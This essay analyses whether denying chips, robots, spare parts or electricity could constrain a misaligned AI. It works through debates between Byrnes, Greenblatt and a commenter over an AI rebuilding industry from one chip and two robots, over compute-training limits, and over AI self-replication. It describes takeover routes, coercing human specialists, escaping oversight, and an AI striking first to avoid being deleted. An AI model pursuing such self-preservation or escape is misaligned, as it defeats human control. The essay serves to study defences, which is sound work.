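If running a whole industry took 10,000 chips, a stock of 100,000 that wore out together would last 13 years, near the low end of the essay's range. If the chips failed at random, the stock would last 26 years, longer than the essay's upper limit but perhaps shorter than the decades Lee has in mind. If Cotra is right and the AI had already automated most of the industry, even 13 years could be plenty.

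Efficiency would also reduce how much chipmaking the AI had to rebuild. If 9% of its chips failed each year, it would need 900 new ones a year to keep 10,000 running, whereas Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in a single quarter. Byrnes suggests printing circuits with electron beams, which is far slower than printing them with ultraviolet light but requires simpler machines. A small factory would still need pure silicon, chemicals and hundreds of processing steps that work reliably, and if its chips were cruder, the AI might need to make more of them.

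An AI that expected to need 50 years would have to start saving chips immediately. In the storage example, it could keep 10,000 running for 69 years, but only by switching off the other 90,000 at the start. It would then have a tenth of its possible workforce when it had the most to build.

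## What could humans still withhold from an AI that needs few chips?

Suppose the efficiency reply is right, and a misaligned AI can do expert work on a handful of chips that will last for decades. Refusing to sell it new chips would then have little effect for a long time. People could still try to outgrow it with their own AI systems, cut off its electricity, or deny it the robots and skilled workers it needs to act in the physical world.

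### When both sides use the same methods

Efficiency gives an AI no advantage over a rival that is equally efficient. If both sides need the same number of chips per copy, that number cancels out:

AI's copies / rival copies = AI's chips / rival chips

An AI with 100,000 chips facing a rival with 20 million can run one copy for every 200 the rival can run. Suppose that each year the AI loses 9% of its chips and the rival's stock grows 2.5-fold, roughly the recent growth in sales of computing power. After three years, the ratio is one to about 4,100. Most of the rival's chips would be doing ordinary work, but even 1% of them could run about 41 times as many copies as the AI could.

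The formula assumes that people know the AI's methods. They might never see what the AI discovers, even though it could read whatever they publish. With few chips, however, it could run few experiments. The formula also assumes that the AIs on the human side work for humans. If they are copies of the misaligned model, or similar training has given them similar goals, a larger stock of chips could strengthen the misaligned AI's side.

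Byrnes expects both assumptions to fail in the scenario he describes in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a small group will find a new kind of AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in two years at most. Weaker AIs might already be working all over the world, but he thinks the new one could outbid or overpower them. The first AI to seize extra chips would also become better at seizing more.

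Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that early versions of any new method are inefficient. He expects somebody with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. He also estimates that going from skilled human play at the board game Go to far above the best human took roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes answered that a new method won't do anything impressive that language models can't do until it is almost complete, so nobody will get much warning.

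If Greenblatt is right, people will have capable AIs running on far more hardware when the small AI appears, and the number of chips will matter. In Byrnes's scenario, only the small AI has the better method, and its rivals' chips count for much less until other people learn it. The history of language models fits Greenblatt's view better, but Byrnes predicts a break with that history.

### Acts that don't require a lead

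Byrnes doubts that a lead would protect people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that causing some catastrophes, such as a deliberate pandemic, requires a certain absolute level of ability. He thinks one or a few AIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably reach that level, even if much smarter AIs existed elsewhere. He is answering the objection that what an AI on a gaming PC can do hardly matters, because an AI on a large cluster will always be smarter.

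The better AIs would help only if people used them for defence. Byrnes compares this with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Most of the many intelligent people and powerful institutions that could try to ban it aren't trying, and some support it. He expects similar failures with AI, either because people coordinate poorly or because attacking is easier than defending.

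However, the ability an attacker needs depends on the defences. If laboratories detect a new disease within days and factories can make a vaccine quickly, an attack has to be much more sophisticated to do the same damage. A lead in AI can therefore matter even for this kind of act, provided people use it to build working defences beforehand. That takes factories, stockpiles and trained staff as well as good ideas. Byrnes's argument is strong against anyone who relies on the lead alone. Whether governments would prepare is harder to predict from one example, since they have cooperated against other dangers, such as the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

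Causing a catastrophe also wouldn't give the AI a chip factory, and if it killed the people who maintain its hardware, it might destroy itself. An AI that plans far ahead therefore has a reason to wait, but not every AI would. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists reasons why an AI weaker than humanity might attack anyway. It might expect people to delete it and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might want something less than control of the world, or overestimate its strength. Threatening to withhold chips would not deter an AI that expected to be deleted within months.

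### Surviving, ruling and running an industry

Needing few chips helps an AI much more with some tasks than others. To survive for a while, it needs at least one copy of itself, and preferably several in different places in case of an accident.

The number of copies a misaligned AI needs to hold power depends on the opposition. If it wanted to monitor all 8 billion people itself, and one copy could follow 1,000 people, it would need 8 million copies. It could manage with far fewer if it persuaded or frightened people into monitoring one another, as human dictators do, but then it would depend on those people. If other AIs opposed it, it would also need enough copies to match them, and greater efficiency would help both sides.

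Running an industry takes many copies even without opposition. Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. If the figure is 20 million, and a copy working around the clock replaces about four people who work 40 hours a week, the AI needs roughly 5 million copies. At ten chips per copy, it would need 50 million chips, more than twice as many H100-equivalents as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. At one chip per copy, it would need 5 million.

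| Task | Copies | Chips at ten per copy | Chips at one per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving for a while | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Monitoring everyone directly | 8 million | 80 million | 8 million |
| Replacing 20 million workers | 5 million | 50 million | 5 million |

These figures are only illustrations. Copies that share one set of parameters need fewer chips each, and an AI that wanted a small supply of chips wouldn't have to replace the whole existing chip industry. But it would still need some way to do every step of production, because halving the output doesn't halve the number of different skills needed. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that has to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

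Unusual cases make full automation harder. Noosphere89, a LessWrong user, cites John Wentworth's experience at a mortgage company that wanted to automate loan approvals. About 90% of the conditions a loan had to meet were easy to automate, but most loans had something odd about them, such as an unfinished roof repair or a former spouse on the title. Automation lost most of its benefit if a person had to look at the loan at all.

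The same could happen in a chip factory run almost entirely by robots. If one repair in a hundred still required a human specialist, the specialists could stop production by refusing to do it. But the AI would have to find only a few willing specialists, and paying or threatening a few people is easier than controlling a whole workforce.

Byrnes rejects a stronger claim about human labour, that even an all-powerful AI would keep people as slaves because their brains are such remarkable machines. An AI that could run a human-level mind on one gaming graphics card would have little reason to keep people for their brains, though it might still keep them for manual labour until it had good robots.

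### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Byrnes expects that almost as soon as AGI exists, some AGI will be able to survive indefinitely without people. *Foom & Doom 1* says that such an AI could kill everyone and rebuild an economy after very little preparation, and cites his earlier post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for the details. A commenter disputed this at length, and their exchange shows how much depends on the starting conditions.

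The commenter thought the main question was how much practical logistics would slow down a superintelligence. Molecular machines that could build anything from local materials would remove the need for long supply chains. But inventing them, if they are possible at all, would take at least a year of physical experiments. A program that learns Go gets perfect feedback without physical experiments, whereas each failed experiment uses up time and materials.

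Byrnes replied that an AI wouldn't need such machines. It could quickly obtain money and computers, then get people to work for it by hiring, tricking or threatening them. If the electric grid later failed, the AI could rebuild from a single chip with a solar panel and a robot that could make more robots. The commenter answered that this equipment also depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. They estimated that rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because easily accessible resources would be scarcer and the AI would have little computing power, but didn't explain how they arrived at those numbers.

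Byrnes simplified the scenario to find the exact point of disagreement. In his version, every human dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots build more robots from scrap, and each time they salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks.

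Solar cells can work for 30 years, Byrnes wrote, and chips can last for decades with good care. If one robot broke, another could repair it. Students had built clumsy remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, and good engineers could make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. Making semiconductors would take the AI a long time, but it would have as long as it needed. Its factories could be simpler than ours because they wouldn't have to be cheap. Byrnes imagined square kilometres of warehouses full of slow electron-beam machines, which no company would pay for. He added that brains prove computing devices can be grown from plants and oxygen, so an AI might eventually grow its own.

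The commenter replied that the power stations would fail and the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI with no electricity to build anything after two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He admitted that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts.

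The commenter had not realised that the AI in the scenario was off the grid. Assuming it was, they agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and that a misaligned AGI would threaten humanity's existence.

They still disagreed about how an AI would gain power while people were alive. Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't do what Joseph Stalin did with only human intelligence. The commenter replied that Stalin took years, started from an important office and formed alliances he later broke. He also took over a country that other people kept running, so he never had to build a civilisation from nothing. The commenter expected a successful AI takeover to look similar, with AIs automating the economy before they dispensed with people. That would give people time and make precautions inside AI companies more useful.

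The commenter also expected AI to become more efficient, but thought this mattered little to the immediate danger. In their view, people would lose control earlier, while advanced AI still needed large data centres. By the time a superintelligent AI could run on personal computers alone, it would either be benevolent or have killed nearly everyone.

That conclusion follows only if large clusters reach superintelligence well before small ones do, and Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about whether they will. The conclusion is also about superintelligence, and an AI at the level of a good engineer might fit on personal computers much sooner, while people still control everything else.

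### What would fail first

The commenter was right to concede that the scenario doesn't fail within weeks. But Byrnes gives lifetimes for the panel and the chip, and other parts could wear out sooner.

An AI would need several solar panels to run one chip continuously at full power. A 400-watt panel produces an average of perhaps 70 watts over day and night, while an RTX 4090 can draw 450. One panel could therefore run the card at full power for less than four hours a day, and running it continuously would take six or seven. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs ten data-centre chips, which at 700 watts each would take about 100 panels, before counting cooling. Five million such chips would take about 50 million panels. The world already has billions of panels, so the robots wouldn't have to manufacture any at first, but they would have to collect, mount and connect them.

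Batteries are another weak point. A car battery usually lasts a few years, and less if the AI drains it every night. Without working batteries, the AI could run only by day, and stopping every night would wear out its chips faster. Larger batteries from electric cars would last longer, but they are heavy, and a clumsy robot might struggle to remove one.

Starting with only two robots would also be risky for the AI. Suppose each has a 5% chance of breaking down in any week, and the other can repair it by the next week. The chance that both break down in the same week is 0.25%, so on average this would happen after about eight years, leaving nothing to make repairs. At a 20% weekly risk, it would happen after about six months. With ten robots, even at the higher risk, the chance that all of them break down in a given week is about one in ten million. The AI would therefore be in most danger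 at the beginning, and a factory with 1,000 working robots would be a much safer place to start than a house with two.

Each robot also has to build its replacement before it wears out. If building a robot takes another robot six months, the population grows if robots last two years but dies out if they last three months. Lee's worry about a motor that fails after a week therefore matters more here than the price of the chips. Students' robots can make coffee under human control, but even cooking a meal is far easier than building a motor or repairing a gearbox with salvaged parts.

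Byrnes also overestimates the number of chips. He expects robots to find hundreds of millions of GPUs in large data centres, but chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even 20 million is plenty for an AI that needs one card per copy, and gaming cards in people's homes would add to the total.

All this assumes that no people are left. Survivors could look for the robots, disconnect the panels and refuse to sell spare parts. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI building ordinary robots would be visible, so people could attack before it finished. It suggests that an AI might avoid this by first gaining control of one country through human figureheads and building its robots there. The essay identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and gives a rough guess of about a year for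 the whole project. That seems very short, since people need three to five years to build a single advanced chip factory.

People who control spare robot motors, bearings and batteries could restrict an AI even if it had more chips than it could use. But most of these parts are ordinary products with many makers, so refusing to supply them would be much harder to organise than a ban on advanced chips. People can also build robots from scrap parts, but nobody has made a modern AI chip that way.

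### Overseeing chips when models keep shrinking

Governments could monitor large groups of chips to stop a misaligned AI from spreading or to keep anyone from building one. More efficient algorithms make this harder because the same ability needs fewer chips every year.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and those who keep spending the same amount get a better model (the performance effect). If efficiency triples, a model that cost $100 million to train costs $33 million, and a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $300 million. Leading developers can therefore stay ahead even as last year's abilities spread to others.

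The time this gives people to prepare depends on the difference in compute and the rate of progress. If a leader uses R times as much training compute as a follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g a year, the follower is behind by

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 1,000, the lag is 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year. It is 2.5 years at MIRI's median of 16-fold and 1.7 years at the weighted average of 57-fold. The follower can also shorten the lag by buying more chips. These years are useful if the leader tests new models for dangerous abilities and warns others, so that people can build defences before the same abilities need only a few chips.

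An isolated AI with a shrinking stock of chips would benefit from the access effect because it could keep its abilities on fewer chips. It would gain little from the performance effect because it couldn't keep its spending on compute constant. But an AI that already had its weights could use its existing abilities without training anything, so the lag described above would offer no protection against it.

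**Lowering the limits.** One response is to restrict training above a certain amount of compute and lower that limit as methods improve, since a fixed limit would become less effective each year. In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. The table shows how far an illustrative limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall in three years to keep blocking the same ability. The last column shows how long 100 chips would take to do that much computation at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each.

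| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after three years | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 289 days |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 11 days |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 32 hours |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.7 hours |

At the fastest of these rates, the limit would soon forbid fairly ordinary work. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter student model on 400,000 examples takes more computation than the limit in the last row. Regulators would have to supervise universities and small companies as well as a few giant data centres, which would make the rules more expensive and less popular. Regulators would also have to keep revising the limit using estimates of progress that vary widely.

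Training compute is an incomplete measure too, because it leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher and the extra compute a model uses when it reasons for longer. MIRI ran a project in 2026 on how the growing use of inference compute might affect training limits. A limit on training also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. To address such a model, governments would have to know what chips are being used for beyond training.

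MIRI is also studying technical checks, such as limiting the speed of the connections between chips so that inspectors can verify that nobody is using them for training. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, whereas running one usually requires less communication. Such a check could let companies keep selling AI services under an agreement that prevents them from building more powerful models.

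**Restricting research.** An agreement could instead slow efficiency gains by restricting the research behind them. This would help keep the limits useful and deprive an isolated AI of new methods to copy. Byrnes considers it unrealistic. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the decisive advance to come from researchers who publish experiments with small, harmless-looking models, and he can't imagine governments treating those papers like nuclear secrets. He mentions that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

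Campaigns against large language models could even help the researchers who worry Byrnes most, those trying to replace language models with something more powerful. These researchers can agree that language models are dangerous and present their own work as the safe alternative. Byrnes thinks most of them sincerely believe this.

Byrnes expects that if a superintelligence needs only a gaming card, tens of thousands of people or groups will be able to train one once the method is known. He writes that even a group that preferred to use ten H100s would be nearly impossible to govern. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals. He still thinks it is slightly better for governments to know where the giant data centres are.

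The commenter Noosphere89 argues that restricting data centres would help even if AI needs a new method, because many efficiency gains depend on scale. They cite the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, to argue that a well-timed restriction could slow progress fourfold. This argument is more convincing for language models, where researchers have measured such gains, than for the brain-like system Byrnes expects. Neither view offers much hope of keeping a method secret or scarce permanently.

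An agreement also has to deal with governments that cheat or refuse to join. MIRI has published replies to both objections, and in April 2026 it examined whether secret training spread across many sites could undermine a pause. Both problems get worse as algorithms become more efficient, because such governments can reach the same result with a smaller project.

If oversight of training failed, an AI might still not escape. In 2024, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether AIs could survive and multiply outside human control. It found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable AIs doing this on a large scale. The analysis considered a possible future and didn't show that the AIs of 2024 could do it. Smaller models increase the danger because each copy costs less to run and fits on more computers.

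### How quickly each refusal would take effect

Refusing to supply chips is the slowest of these measures, and algorithmic efficiency weakens it the most. An AI with a large stock of chips might not need replacements for ten years, or for much longer if each copy needed fewer chips over time. Refusing to supply robots and spare parts could have an effect within months, because moving machines tend to wear out faster than chips. More efficient algorithms wouldn't make a robot's bearings last longer, though better control software might reduce the strain on them.

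Cutting the power to a data centre shuts it down almost at once, or when its backup generators run out of fuel. This works equally well however efficient the AI is, provided people know where every copy is. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* similarly argues that an AI that still depends on a few data centres remains vulnerable to power cuts, sabotage and military strikes.

If an AI has already spread, people would have to find every site that holds a copy. Turning off a region's electricity would stop copies that depended on the grid, but it would also stop water pumps, hospitals and food storage. Leaders might wait too long to do this because they weren't sure the AI was dangerous. They would also need another way to coordinate if their communications relied on the same power supply.

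The threat of a quick shutdown may also make an AI act sooner. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model expecting its developers to replace it within months may have to act at its first chance of success. Such an AI would have had little time to build robots, stockpile chips or copy itself elsewhere. If most of its copies were still in its developers' data centres, the people there could stop those copies by turning off the power.
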